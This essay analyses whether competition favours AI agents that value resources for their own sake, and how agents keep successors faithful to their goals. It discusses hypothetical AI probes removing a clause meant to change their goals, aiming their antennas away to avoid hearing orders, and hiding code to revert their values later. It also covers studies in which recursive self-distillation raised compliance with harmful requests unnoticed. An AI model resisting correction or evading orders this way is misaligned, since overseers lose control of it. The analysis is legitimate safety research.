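An agent with no taste for stars turns down a star for which d is −0.02, even though such stars raise its chance of success by 0.01 on average. The true average increase reaches zero when d is −0.04, so the best taste is y = 0.04. With this taste, the agent takes every star that is worth having on average and no others.

Samuelson and Swinkels argued that evolution doesn't just improve the agent's beliefs because a taste is much easier to evolve than an understanding. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever liking works best, however complicated the reasons it works. An animal that ate carrots because it understood vitamin A would need a far more elaborate brain, and brains use a lot of energy. This suggests that direct desires are easier to acquire and use less energy, as well as being more reliable, at least when they have to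 evolve by trial and error. These advantages are smaller over the Eudaimonians, who can put a technical library on every probe.

Samuelson and Swinkels also mentioned an argument by Robson that tastes help animals learn. An animal that judged its diet only by how many descendants it had would have very few results to learn from, while one that enjoyed certain nutrients could learn from every meal. The Eudaimonians have a similar problem if they judge their strategy only by how many happy lives they create, because they get no results until the race is over.

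Imperfect reasoning can also lead selection to favour a dislike. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, accepting and rejecting an option both succeed 25% of the time on average, and the agent's estimates of both chances are right on average. But the agent knows its exact chance of success if it accepts, while its signal about rejecting is uninformative, even though rejecting always has a 25% chance of success. When the agent is undecided, its true chance of success averages only about 18% if it accepts, compared with 25% if it rejects. Selection would therefore favour a dislike of the option. Similarly, if agents tended to overrate resources in close cases, selection would favour those that slightly disliked resources.

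How strongly an agent should want a resource may also depend on the situation. A hunter can often tell when a trip would be dangerous, but may not realise when food is plentiful that a famine could come next year. He does best if he relies mostly on his own judgement to decide whether to hunt, but finds it hard to refuse a steak already in front of him. Samuelson and Swinkels suggested that this is why cashews on the table are much more tempting than cashews in the pantry. Agents with imperfect judgement might therefore come to strongly want resources within reach without having much desire to look for more.

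### When a direct desire misfires

An agent that directly wants a particular resource can go on wanting it after the desire stops being useful. For example, people's liking for rich food served them well when food was scarce, but it leads many of them to overeat now that food is abundant.

Suppose again that the reasoned agent loses 0.1% of its growth to mistakes. The direct agent makes no such mistakes, but in some years the resource is useless, and the direct agent wastes half of that year's growth collecting it anyway. The reasoned agent notices at once and does something else.

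| How often the resource is useless | Growth the reasoned agent loses | Growth the direct agent loses | Which grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% | None | Direct |
| 1 year in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | Direct |
| 1 year in 500 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Neither |
| 1 year in 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | Reasoned |

A direct desire works best where conditions rarely change. A probe that meets similar stars for a billion years might do well if it wanted stars for their own sake. But a trader who wanted a particular commodity for its own sake would probably lose a lot of money when demand for it fell.

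An agent can avoid this problem by wanting something more general, such as growth in everything it and its copies hold. It will then give up a resource that has stopped being useful. But it also has to work out which resources lead to growth, so it loses most of the simplicity that made a direct desire reliable. The terminal accumulator that would be the strongest competitor therefore has to reason almost as much as the Eudaimonians do.

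### Partial accumulators

Carlsmith suggested that an agent may gain a competitive advantage by starting to value instrumental goods intrinsically. If so, selection pushes agents towards becoming locusts. When an audience member pointed out that the first such agents would only be "half-locusts", Carlsmith replied that selection would still push in the same direction and that much the same remedies would apply.

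Selection would push agents all the way only if each further step helped. In the example of the nearby stars, the first steps can help while later ones do harm. Suppose the agent's estimates of how much a star would raise its chance of success are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows how well the agent does with different strengths of desire for stars.

| Taste for taking stars (y) | Share of stars taken | Average increase in chance of success per star offered |
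|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.25 percentage points |
| 0.04 | 54% | 7.29 percentage points |
| 0.08 | 58% | 7.25 percentage points |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 2 percentage points |

A slight desire for stars helps a little, but doubling it removes the whole benefit. An agent that wants stars enough to take every one does far worse than an agent with no desire for them. Selection here therefore favours agents that collect some of the stars but not all.

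The best taste is stronger if the agent's judgement is worse. If the true increase were 0.02 + 0.05d, making the estimates much less informative, the best taste would be 0.4, and the agent would take 90% of the stars. Samuelson and Swinkels gave blinking as a natural example. People can delay a blink, but only for a few seconds, presumably because they hardly ever have a good reason to delay it longer. Selection would produce nearly complete accumulators if agents' doubts about gathering resources were justified as rarely as that.

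What a partial accumulator does after the race depends on whether it likes taking stars or having them. An agent that likes taking stars loses nothing by spending them once there are no more to take, but even a slight taste for having them can stop a very patient agent from ever spending them. The two tastes might be equally useful during the race, so selection need not favour the taste for taking, which leaves room for happy lives.

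### Whether competition can favour recognisable values

Agents could also come to value useful things other than resources for their own sake. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argued that competition also created affection, curiosity and a sense of justice. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured people who liked their friends and got angry with cheats. He thought that many competing AI systems might develop similar values for similar reasons.

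Millidge did not expect this to happen everywhere. It requires agents of roughly equal power who can gain by working together, communicate well, and remember how others have treated them. They must also be unable to calculate everything. In his view, rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts people use because they can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them.

Suppose a thief gains 1 unit from a successful theft and loses 50 if caught. If she steals only when she feels sure of getting away with it, and is right 95% of the time, she can expect to lose about 1.55 units per theft. She would do better never to steal, and a simple horror of stealing would ensure that she never did. But if she were right 99% of the time, she could expect to gain 0.49 units per theft, and the horror would make her miss that gain. Millidge accepted that agents with enough computing power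 might keep cooperating without having values in the moral philosopher's sense.

This is the same reasoning that Samuelson and Swinkels applied to steak. If faulty judgement can lead selection to favour a love of resources, it can also lead selection to favour a love of friends or a dislike of theft, and an agent may well end up with all of them. Millidge also pointed out that fierce competition among plankton has produced many species, not one that displaced all the others. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising in ways to beat it. Locusts might similarly become easier to beat as they became more common, which could stop them from taking over completely.

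Several readers of the talk objected that such values might not be much like ours. One thought that evolution could have given another species of tool-using omnivores social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another argued that people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them lets fast, selfish replicators exploit them. A third compared AI systems to companies, which can have reputations and keep agreements. That reader said that nobody cares about a company for its own sake, and thought a world containing only companies would be dead.

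Another reader doubted that the drives Millidge described would prevail once AI systems could copy themselves. An AI system that obtained more chips could run copies of itself on them, and those copies would then go after more chips. Such a system would need friends much less, since it could make its own allies. The human record is also discouraging, because people developed kindness mostly among others of similar power and have often treated weaker animals very badly.

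A reader of Carlsmith's talk distinguished two things people call "values": strategies by which something survives, and goals that may have nothing to do with survival. Friendship could last because it is a good strategy, so competition could preserve it among the Locusts without giving them the Eudaimonians' wish to fill the universe with happy lives, which is a goal of the second kind.

### Whether better reasoners lose the handicap

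More capable Eudaimonians would make fewer mistakes. If they misjudged 1 opportunity in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, their handicap would fall from 0.1% of growth to 0.001%. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a taste for steak becomes a disadvantage once the agent fully understands its situation, because the taste can then only lead it to eat steak when it shouldn't. A love of stars would put a perfect reasoner at the same disadvantage.

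However, the perfect reasoner in the model wants descendants, which is what selection rewards. It resembles an expander that wants everything it holds to grow and has no special fondness for stars. The Eudaimonians can do equally well only while whatever helps them compete also helps them create happy lives. If burning a galaxy would help them compete but leave them able to create fewer happy lives, better reasoning would only make them more certain that they shouldn't burn it.

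Better reasoning may not remove all of the Eudaimonians' mistakes if their rivals improve too. A clever rival could plant evidence that distant stars are useless for happy lives, and the Eudaimonians would have to see through it. The same trick would not work on the Locusts, although a rival could still deceive them about where the stars were.

The Eudaimonians could protect themselves by doing most of their reasoning at home, where they have time and large computers, and sending the conclusion out with their probes. The probes then wouldn't need to be clever enough to work out why stars matter. But they would still need to notice if conditions changed so much that the conclusion was no longer true, and that ability would make it possible to fool them.

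## Why an agent might turn itself or its successor into a pure accumulator

The Eudaimonians could build probes that want stars for their own sake, so that rivals couldn't fool the probes about what distant stars are good for. But such probes would have no reason to use any of their stars to create happy lives, so the Eudaimonians would end up filling the universe with Locusts.

Any instrumental accumulator that expects terminal accumulators to win faces the same dilemma over whether to turn itself, or the successor it sends out, into a pure accumulator, which wants only resources. Suppose a civilization that values happy lives expects to end up with 20 galaxies if it keeps its values and 100 if it gives them up. By its current values, keeping them is worth 20 galaxies of happy lives and giving them up is worth nothing, even if it would end up with a million galaxies instead of 100. The change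 is worthwhile only if some of the resources are eventually used for the original end, or if it leads someone else to serve that end.

### Why agents usually protect their goals

Omohundro thought the most precious part of a rational system is the description of what it wants. In his example, a chess robot would resist being made to care about draughts as well, because the change would lead it to play less chess. The robot would judge the change by its current goal, and almost any other goal is worse by that standard.

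Bostrom called this instrumental value "goal-content integrity" and argued that it is in a sense more basic than survival. A software agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy if the others keep working towards the same goal. For the Eudaimonians, a probe that comes to value stars for their own sake is worse than one destroyed by a meteorite, because it would compete with them using all their technology.

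There are exceptions. Omohundro suggested that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a system defeated in war would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. Suppose a civilization that would hold 100 galaxies if it survived has a 90% chance of being destroyed if it keeps its values, and no chance if it agrees to devote half of its resources to its conqueror's ends. Refusing gives it an average of 10 galaxies for its own ends, and agreeing gives it 50. But such a bargain serves the old goal only because the agent keeps part of that goal.

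People sometimes change what they value on purpose, too. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He thought such a person might already want to become someone who cares about another individual in this way. The Eudaimonians, by contrast, don't want to become lovers of stars.

### What a real change can do that imitation cannot

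An agent that can see how a terminal accumulator would act can usually act that way itself. Bostrom made a similar point about agents that might adopt altruistic goals for the evidence this would give them about how others behave. He argued that such agents could get the same evidence by choosing at each moment as if they had those goals.

The Eudaimonians are already willing to burn galaxies whenever that wins them more galaxies than it destroys. A Locust can also increase its share by burning more galaxies than it wins. But the Eudaimonians want as many galaxies as possible for happy lives, so a larger share of fewer galaxies gives them no reason to become Locusts.

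An agent can gain more by really changing its values than by imitating different ones if other agents can see the change and respond to it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give three conditions for an AI system to want to change its own goals: it must expect the change to serve its old goals, care how others will treat it, and have goals that others can at least partly observe. A system that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would not meet these conditions, because it would not need to influence how others treat it.

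In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would be miserable with less than $80 will probably get $80 if the other agent knows this. If both have made themselves this way, both get nothing. In another example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies openly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, so the universe ends up with more paperclips.

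Threats are a more ordinary case. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credited Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire for retribution to its goals and then show those goals to a possible attacker. Retaliating after an attack may only waste resources, so an agent without this desire would not do it, and the attacker would know that.

### Making oneself irrational for good reasons

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) discusses a case Parfit first described in the 1980s. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber may kill them all anyway to avoid being caught. In front of the robber, the man takes a drug that makes him insane for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has good reason to leave. Until the drug wears off, the man treats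 his love for his children as a reason to beat them and his wish to keep his manuscripts as a reason to burn them.

Parfit thought it was rational for the man to take the drug but irrational for him to act as he did afterwards. He was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that if a disposition is beneficial to have, it is rational to act on it. In another of Parfit's examples, two people who can't hide their intentions are alone on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys. The second person makes himself ignore all threats, which is his only way to avoid becoming a slave. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. Parfit thought it would be irrational to refuse, because refusing would now be fatal, even though it had been rational for the second person to become someone who refuses.

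If Parfit is right, the Eudaimonians could have good reason to become lovers of stars and still, by their original standards, make a terrible mistake if they kept collecting stars after the race. Parfit also describes a writer, Kate, who wants above all to write good books and sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. She cares about her own happiness, and by that standard she works too hard, but if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. Kate's obsession makes her happy while she has it, but a probe's love of stars creates no happy lives along the way, so the Eudaimonians would need it to stop.

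Parfit pointed out that an agent would do even better by only appearing to change. Gauthier replied that people are too easy to read for this to work reliably. His reply may apply less well to civilizations, which could show a rival one fleet and launch another.

### The manager who loves sales

Economists have calculated how much an agent can gain by handing its decisions to someone with different values. In the 1980s John Vickers, and then Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, asked why a firm's owner might want a manager who cares about more than profit. Suppose two firms make the same product and choose at the same time how much to make. Each unit costs c to make and sells for a − Q, where Q is the firms' total output. If both managers care only about profit, each firm makes (a − c)/3 units and earns (a − c)²/9.

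Now suppose one owner publicly hires a manager who values each sale at θ on top of the profit it brings in. This manager behaves as if each unit cost θ less to make, so she makes more than an ordinary manager would, whatever the other firm does. The other firm sees this coming. It expects a lower price and cuts its own output to (a − c − θ)/3, which leaves more of the market for the first firm. The first owner's profit is

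(a − c − θ)(a − c + 2θ)/9

which is highest when θ is (a − c)/4. If both owners hire such managers, each does best to choose a θ of (a − c)/5, given what the other has chosen. The table shows the results, with figures in dollars for a = 100 and c = 40.

| Who hires a manager who loves sales | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | (a − c)²/9 = 400 | (a − c)²/9 = 400 |
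| Only the first | (a − c)²/8 = 450 | (a − c)²/16 = 225 |
| Both | 2(a − c)²/25 = 288 | 2(a − c)²/25 = 288 |

Each owner gains by hiring a manager who loves sales if the other doesn't, but if both do, both earn less than if neither had. Neither can then do better by switching back to an ordinary manager alone, since an owner who did so would earn only $256.

A rival that can't see the contract won't cut its output. If the second firm keeps making 20 units while the first firm's manager secretly values each sale at an extra $15, she makes 27.5 units. The price then falls to $52.50, and her employer earns about $344 instead of $400. An owner whose contracts nobody can see should therefore hire an ordinary manager.

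When the rival may or may not see the contract, a manager who slightly values sales for their own sake still helps the owner a little. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of seeing the contract and assumes the manager is ordinary if it doesn't. Suppose also that the manager knows whether the rival has seen it. The owner then does best with a manager who values each sale at about $1.35 extra, but this raises her expected profit by less than 50 cents. If the chance is 50%, the best extra value is about $7, and it raises her expected profit by about $12.

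Even a public contract may not convince the second firm. Once that firm has cut its output to 15 units, the first owner could secretly replace her manager with an ordinary one, make 22.5 units instead of 30, and earn $506 instead of $450. If the second firm expects this, it will not cut its output.

Also, the most useful difference between a manager's goals and her employer's is not always a love of growth. If two firms sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices, an owner gains from a manager who is known to like high prices, because the other firm will then raise its prices too. Similarly, if the Eudaimonians' rivals would respond to an aggressive fleet by arming themselves, the Eudaimonians would do better to send a fleet that visibly prefers peace.

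Two features of the firm are missing in space. First, the owner benefits from her manager's love of sales because she keeps the profits. A pure accumulator would be like a manager who kept the profits and used them to build more factories, which would be no use to her. Second, firms can watch each other. If the Eudaimonians changed their values and launched probes at 99% of the speed of light towards a rival 100 million light-years away, the rival would learn of the change only about a million years before the probes arrived. By then it would have settled most of the territory the Eudaimonians had hoped to scare it away from. A visible change of values would matter more among software minds at home, which could respond to one another within seconds.

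### Selection when others can see what an agent wants

A visible love of growth can spread without anyone hiring a manager. Suppose many firms are run by their owners and compete in pairs, and firms that earn more are copied more. In a population that cares only about profit, an owner who openly loves sales earns $450 where others earn $400, so her type spreads. This continues until every owner values each sale at $12 more than the profit it brings. Each firm then earns $288, and an owner who loved sales slightly more or less than the rest would earn even less.

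In 2007 Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a much more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every way a player's preferences could depart from caring only about material success, some amount of that departure helps the player materially because of how others respond. Selection will therefore not leave a population that cares only about material success. They also showed that this can hold when players see each other's preferences imperfectly.

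This argument works against Locusts as well as for them. An expander that cares only about the growth of everything it and its copies hold wants what selection rewards, much like an owner who cares only about profit. But if rivals can see that it cares about nothing else, it may lose to an agent that also values revenge or keeping its word.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, also in 2007, allowed players to have any preferences. They found that if players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if both followed it. Owners who love sales fail this test, because each firm would earn $450 instead of $288 if both made only 15 units. A new type that made 15 units when matched with its own kind, and otherwise behaved like everyone else, would earn more than the others and spread. If players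 can't see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if each player does as well materially as it can, given what the other does. In the example, each firm then makes 20 units, as if both owners cared only about profit.

Hidden preferences can still matter if the two firms are the only ones competing. The owner whose manager secretly loves sales earns $344, less than the $400 she could have earned, but her rival earns only $250. If each firm grew in proportion to its profit, hers would come to dominate the industry. But among thousands of such pairs, it would fall behind firms that earned $400. Selection between a few large civilizations could therefore favour a change that leaves a civilization with less than it could have had.

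Miller and colleagues imagined a much harsher competition. Many AI systems need the same limited resources to survive, all have the same technology, none can agree to hold back, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each system can gain a little by giving less weight to its original goal and more to whatever makes others treat it well. For example, others will prefer an ally that puts 51% of its concern on not betraying its friends over one that puts 50%, all else being equal. Even a system that began as a paperclip maximizer ends up hardly caring about paperclips, because all the survivors come to want nearly the same thing.

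An agent can become something close to a terminal accumulator in this way, through a series of reasonable steps. Suppose an agent that values paperclips will be destroyed, and no paperclips made, unless it changes its values. Keeping only 1% of its concern for paperclips is then an improvement even by its original values. Giving up the last 1% would not be an improvement unless someone else would then make paperclips, so these steps alone should not produce a pure accumulator. The systems also become devoted to influencing one another, and allies may be impressed by loyalty rather than a love of resources.

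An agent that changes its goals more than once can also end up opposing what it first wanted. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer ally and come to value both objects equally. A powerful newcomer that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximizer could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was a loss by its original goal. But the more easily an agent's past goals can undo its present ones, the less its allies will trust it.

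### How reliable a way back would have to be

The man who drugged himself knew that the drug would wear off. The Eudaimonians could try something similar by giving their probes a love of stars and a clause that would later turn them back to creating happy lives. If the Eudaimonians would end up with a share x of the universe by keeping their values and a share y by changing them, the change pays only if the clause works with a probability above

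x/y

Suppose they start 10 light-years from the Locusts and race them across 10 billion light-years. They may lose speed by checking their reasons for racing or by having scruples about how they race. If they could avoid this by wanting stars for their own sake until the race was over, they would get half of the universe.

| Handicap if they keep their values | Share if they keep their values | Smallest chance of the clause working that makes the change worthwhile |
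|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 49.96% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 8 billion | 1 in 4 billion |

If the patient reply is nearly right, the gain from the change is therefore too small to justify even a small risk that the clause fails. The change is attractive only if wanting stars as a means is a serious disadvantage. It also can't remove the handicap of carrying instructions about happy lives, because a probe that will switch back needs the same instructions, or at least a way to receive them.

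### A date for switching back

The simplest design is a clause that changes the probe's goal on a set date. The probe values stars for a billion years and then starts to create happy lives. But if the probe knows about the clause, it has a billion years to remove it. It also has the same reason to do so that the chess robot had to resist draughts, because after the switch it would use up stars that it now wants to keep.

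Hiding the clause may not help for long. Miller and colleagues described a system that changes its goals to win the trust of others but hides something like a computer virus near its own code to change the goals back later. The changed system can guess that its earlier self might have done this, and might even have altered its memories to conceal it. It therefore spends resources looking for the virus, which is an extra burden in the race. Miller and colleagues expected many kinds of AI system to take such precautions. Rivals who suspect a hidden clause will also be less impressed by the change.

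Perhaps the builders could make the probe care about how many stars it holds until the billionth year and about nothing afterwards. Such a probe wouldn't mind the happy lives planned for later, but it wouldn't protect them either. Bostrom noted that an agent may discard part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. The probe could therefore delete the instructions for creating those lives to save a trillionth of its mass. If it wanted to keep the instructions because of the lives they would bring about, it would be a patient Eudaimonian again and no longer a pure accumulator.

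The Eudaimonians also have to choose the date before they know how long the race will last. A clause that takes effect when no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach would avoid this problem, but a probe that wanted to keep valuing stars for their own sake could prevent the clause from ever taking effect by leaving one small galaxy unsettled.

### A duty to obey later orders

Instead of a date, the probes could carry Shulman's short command to obey orders that follow behind the frontier. This lets the Eudaimonians launch at once and think afterwards, which matters if their values are hard to write down and a rival is close by. If a probe flies at 99% of the speed of light, an order sent a million years after its launch would reach it 100 million years after the launch, or sooner if the probe stopped to build others. Because space is expanding, an order sent too late would never reach the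 most distant galaxies.

Shulman had in mind probes that would serve the Eudaimonians all along. If a probe values obedience above everything else, it gathers stars because those are its present orders. It is then an instrumental accumulator and has no reason to remove the command. If it values stars for their own sake and obeys only when obedience doesn't conflict with that, it will ignore an order to spend them. If it must obey any order it receives but would rather not receive one, it can point its antennas away to avoid hearing the order.

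A duty to obey also means the probe will follow bad orders. A rival might forge an order, or the people at home might come to want something else, which is part of the larger problem of keeping successors faithful.

### A limited mandate

An owner can also limit what her manager may take or use, though a pure accumulator will see that limit as an obstacle. Limiting only how much the manager wants is not enough, as Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips shows.

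In his talk, Omohundro doubted that obstacles of this kind would hold. If designers gave a system a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another agent without that revulsion, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change that instead. A probe clever enough to settle a strange galaxy may be clever enough to do the same. A probe that could only copy a fixed design might keep to its mandate because it could not design a successor without that mandate, but it would do badly on problems its builders had not foreseen.

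A better mandate might give the agent everything it wants. An expander doesn't value what lies behind its frontier, so the Eudaimonians could send expanders ahead and settlers behind to take over each galaxy as the expanders moved on. The expanders would remain terminal accumulators and would have no reason to resist the settlers. But they would burn each galaxy before leaving if this made them any faster. Suppose the Eudaimonians would get an eighth of the universe by doing the racing themselves, while their expanders would win half of it. The plan would then be worthwhile only if the expanders left more than a quarter of each galaxy intact. The settlers might persuade them to do so by beaming energy or better engine designs to the frontier, as long as this added more speed than burning the spared part would.

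## The cost of keeping successors faithful to a goal

The Eudaimonians may end up with pure accumulators by accident, even if they refuse to build them. A race across 10 billion light-years could last about a billion generations of probes, and the plan to spend later works only if the last generation still wants what the first did. Successor fidelity is how closely an agent's copies, descendants or later selves keep its values. In Price's equation, a loss of fidelity belongs to the second term, which measures changes within a line. Selection may still act on how much agents spend to prevent such changes.

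### Agents that need not check

One essayist, writing for an online forum concerned with the long-term effects of AI, objected that the patient reply assumes an agent can pass on its values without using any resources. If it can't, it has to use some to make sure its successors share its values. An agent that is content for any successor to have power can skip these checks and put those resources into growth. The essayist gave a probability of at least 30% that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

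An agent can lose out in many ways by guarding against unfaithful successors. Someone who gives his savings away at 25, for fear of being less generous at 50, is guarding against his later self. At a 5% annual return, the money would have more than tripled by then. A believer may avoid learning new things in case they weaken her faith, and a country may refuse to found colonies because they might break away. The essayist pointed out that many colonies did break away, but that some of them became extremely influential.

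Carlsmith listed the same advantage as one reason that copying a rival's strategy might fail. Some agents may not care what their successors value, and so save the resources that others use to prevent drift.

The essayist called agents "autopoietic" (from the Greek for self-making) if their actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of beings similar to them. Motives don't matter under this definition, so the Eudaimonians would qualify while they were racing, as would a paperclip maximizer or an agent whose moral rules happened to make it powerful. The most effective autopoietic agents will control the future, almost by definition. The definition leaves open how similar a successor has to be, and the value of checking successors depends on that.

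### What fifty generations of checking cost

Suppose two agents start with equal resources and use them to build successors, which then build their own. In each generation, the careful agent and its descendants use 2% of their resources on checks that always preserve their values. The careless agent and its descendants skip the checks, and in each generation 5% of the successors built by agents that still share the original values come to want something else. Successors that change never change back, and all agents compete equally hard whatever they want. The table gives each group's resources as a share of the total held by the careless agent's descendants.

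| Generation | All of the careless agent's descendants | Those that still share its values | The careful agent's descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 82% |
| 25 | 100% | 28% | 60% |
| 50 | 100% | 8% | 36% |

After 50 generations, the careless agent's line is almost three times as large as the careful agent's, but the careful agent has nearly five times as much held by successors that share its values. If both agents originally wanted happy lives, the careful one would get far more of them despite having the smaller line.

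An agent with a final goal should therefore use perfect checks whenever they take up a smaller share of its resources than the share of successors that would otherwise abandon the goal. In this example, an agent that accepts any successor should never use them.

### Whether selection favours imperfect fidelity

The essayist described two opposing pressures. Agents that worry less about fidelity can expand more freely, but agents that make their successors more like themselves have more descendants that resemble them. The essayist concluded that selection should favour some intermediate level of fidelity.

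Real checks would miss some unfaithful successors, and catching the last few might take a lot of resources. Suppose 5% of successors change their values if nobody checks, and each further 1% of resources used for checks halves this share. The table compares the results after 50 generations with those of a line that starts at the same size and never checks.

| Spent on checks | Successors lost in each generation | All descendants | Descendants that share the founder's values |
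|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 61% | 17% |
| 2% | 1.25% | 36% | 19% |
| 3% | 0.63% | 22% | 16% |
| 4% | 0.31% | 13% | 11% |

A founder that cares only about its own end does best, among these options, by spending 2%. It still loses 1.25% of its successors in every generation, but preventing more losses would slow its growth too much.

This supports the essayist's conclusion only if successors that change their ends also tend to change how much they check. If every descendant copies its founder's rule for checking, even if its ends change, the lines that never check will grow fastest, and selection will favour not checking at all.

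The essayist suggested, in what they called "pure, unbridled speculation", that the best level of fidelity is lower near a frontier. Reckless expansion gains more there because resources are unclaimed, and successors are harder to check because conditions are unfamiliar. Where everything already has an owner, the average agent can only replace itself, so recklessness gains less. If this is right, the pressure to be careless would be strongest during the race, when the Eudaimonians most need their successors to be faithful.

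The same pressure would work against a paperclip maximizer, which also has to keep one goal through a long series of changes. The essayist therefore thought that continuing competition would make human values harder to preserve but also make a fanatic less likely to take over everything. They guessed that a future controlled by whatever emerged would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

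### Copying a mind and redesigning one

Shulman expected digital civilizations to have much less trouble with copying errors than animals do, because computers can compare spare copies of their data and repair the differences. Suppose the instructions for creating happy lives take up a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and each bit has a one in a billion chance of being wrong after copying. A probe with only one copy of the instructions would pick up about eight errors each generation.

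Now suppose it carries five sets and settles each bit by majority vote. An error gets through only if at least three sets are wrong in the same place. There are ten ways to choose three sets out of five, so the chance of this happening anywhere in the instructions is about

8 × 10⁹ × 10 × (10⁻⁹)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁷

in each generation. Over a billion generations, a line of probes would have less than one chance in ten million of suffering even one error, provided that errors in different sets are independent. The four extra sets would add only a few billionths to the exabytes of data that the probe has to carry anyway. For probes that copy a fixed design, fidelity is therefore almost free.

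The essayist was more concerned about successors that are not copies. A new kind of mind can't be checked bit by bit against an original. Suppose a neural network wants paperclips and decides to build a better version of itself for new hardware. It may not know how its connections produce this desire, so it can't simply copy the part responsible. Even if it has a component labelled as its goal, a redesigned system that keeps this component unchanged may not pursue the same thing.

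A commenter replied that a civilization able to take stars apart would easily have enough resources to check its successors. The main task would be working out how to give a mind a chosen goal, and the civilization would have to do most of that work only once. The commenter also expected each AI system to redesign itself only a few times before its goals became stable.

Both points would greatly reduce the handicap. If the careful agent spent 20% of its resources once and nothing afterwards, its line would have 80% as much as the careless agent's after any number of generations. If it still spent 2% on each redesign but needed only five, its line would have 90% as much, compared with 36% after fifty.

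The essayist answered that the problem may get harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could almost certainly work out in five minutes how to give a human-level mind the right goals, but perhaps could not do the same for another superintelligence. Selection might also act for what fast minds would experience as a very long time before anyone found a general solution.

A civilization might redesign its AI systems fifty times at home and then send out probes that copy the final design for a billion generations. The careful agent would then begin expanding into space with 36% of its careless rival's resources, but checking would put it little further behind after that. The essayist's argument therefore matters most while designs are still changing, and Shulman's reply matters most afterwards.

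Checking each successor only against its immediate predecessor can also miss a large drift over many redesigns. Suppose an inspector passes any design that keeps at least 95% of what its predecessor valued, and each new design keeps 99%. Every design will pass, but the fiftieth will keep only about 60% of what the first one valued. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, measures each new model's drift from the first model instead of from the one just before it.

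### What today's AI systems pass on

Developers already train new language models on the output of older ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that some preferences pass from the older model to the newer one without anyone intending it. They trained teacher models to answer opinion surveys as one of two opposing groups would, such as Democrats or Republicans. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets that did not ask for opinions, including school arithmetic. They then trained smaller models from three families on those answers alone.

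When the smaller models took the opinion surveys, the students of opposing teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. This was true on average for every set of questions and every family of students, though the size of the difference varied. A civilization would need closer agreement than this to keep its successors faithful to a goal, because a student that leans towards its teacher's opinions may still disagree with it about many things.

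Matching answers may not show how firmly a successor holds its values either. In another of the experiments, some models leaned Democratic from the first stage of training, while others leaned Republican first and switched later. The researchers then trained both kinds on Republican answers. Among models with three stages of earlier training, those that had always leaned Democratic changed 28% of their Democratic answers on average, and those that had switched changed 83%. Checking only which way the models leaned before this extra training would not have revealed the difference.

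*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data. A teacher model told to love a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer the same animal. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in about half of its answers when questions came with the same opening instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in only 13%, compared with 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained the whole student instead of a small set of added parameters. Hidden signals in training data would therefore be a poor way to keep successors faithful to a goal, since their effect depends so heavily on the prompt and the training method.

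Repeated training can also remove a value that a model starts with. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests, which the models at first refused or answered safely. In one version, they added the word "Excellent" to each request, then trained the model to give the resulting answer to the request without that word. The updated model produced the answers for the next round.

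One model complied with 31% of the unsafe requests in a separate test before this training and 97% afterwards. Another went from 26% to 94%. Neither model got worse at mathematics or following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have noticed nothing wrong.

These figures probably overstate the usual danger. The researchers reported results from the point in training when the models behaved worst, and training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect. Refusing harmful requests may also be easier to unlearn than a goal that guides everything a system does. But some harmless requests can also cause the drift. In a separate experiment, the researchers picked out harmless requests that seemed likely to cause it, and a model trained only on its answers to these went from 31% to 83%.

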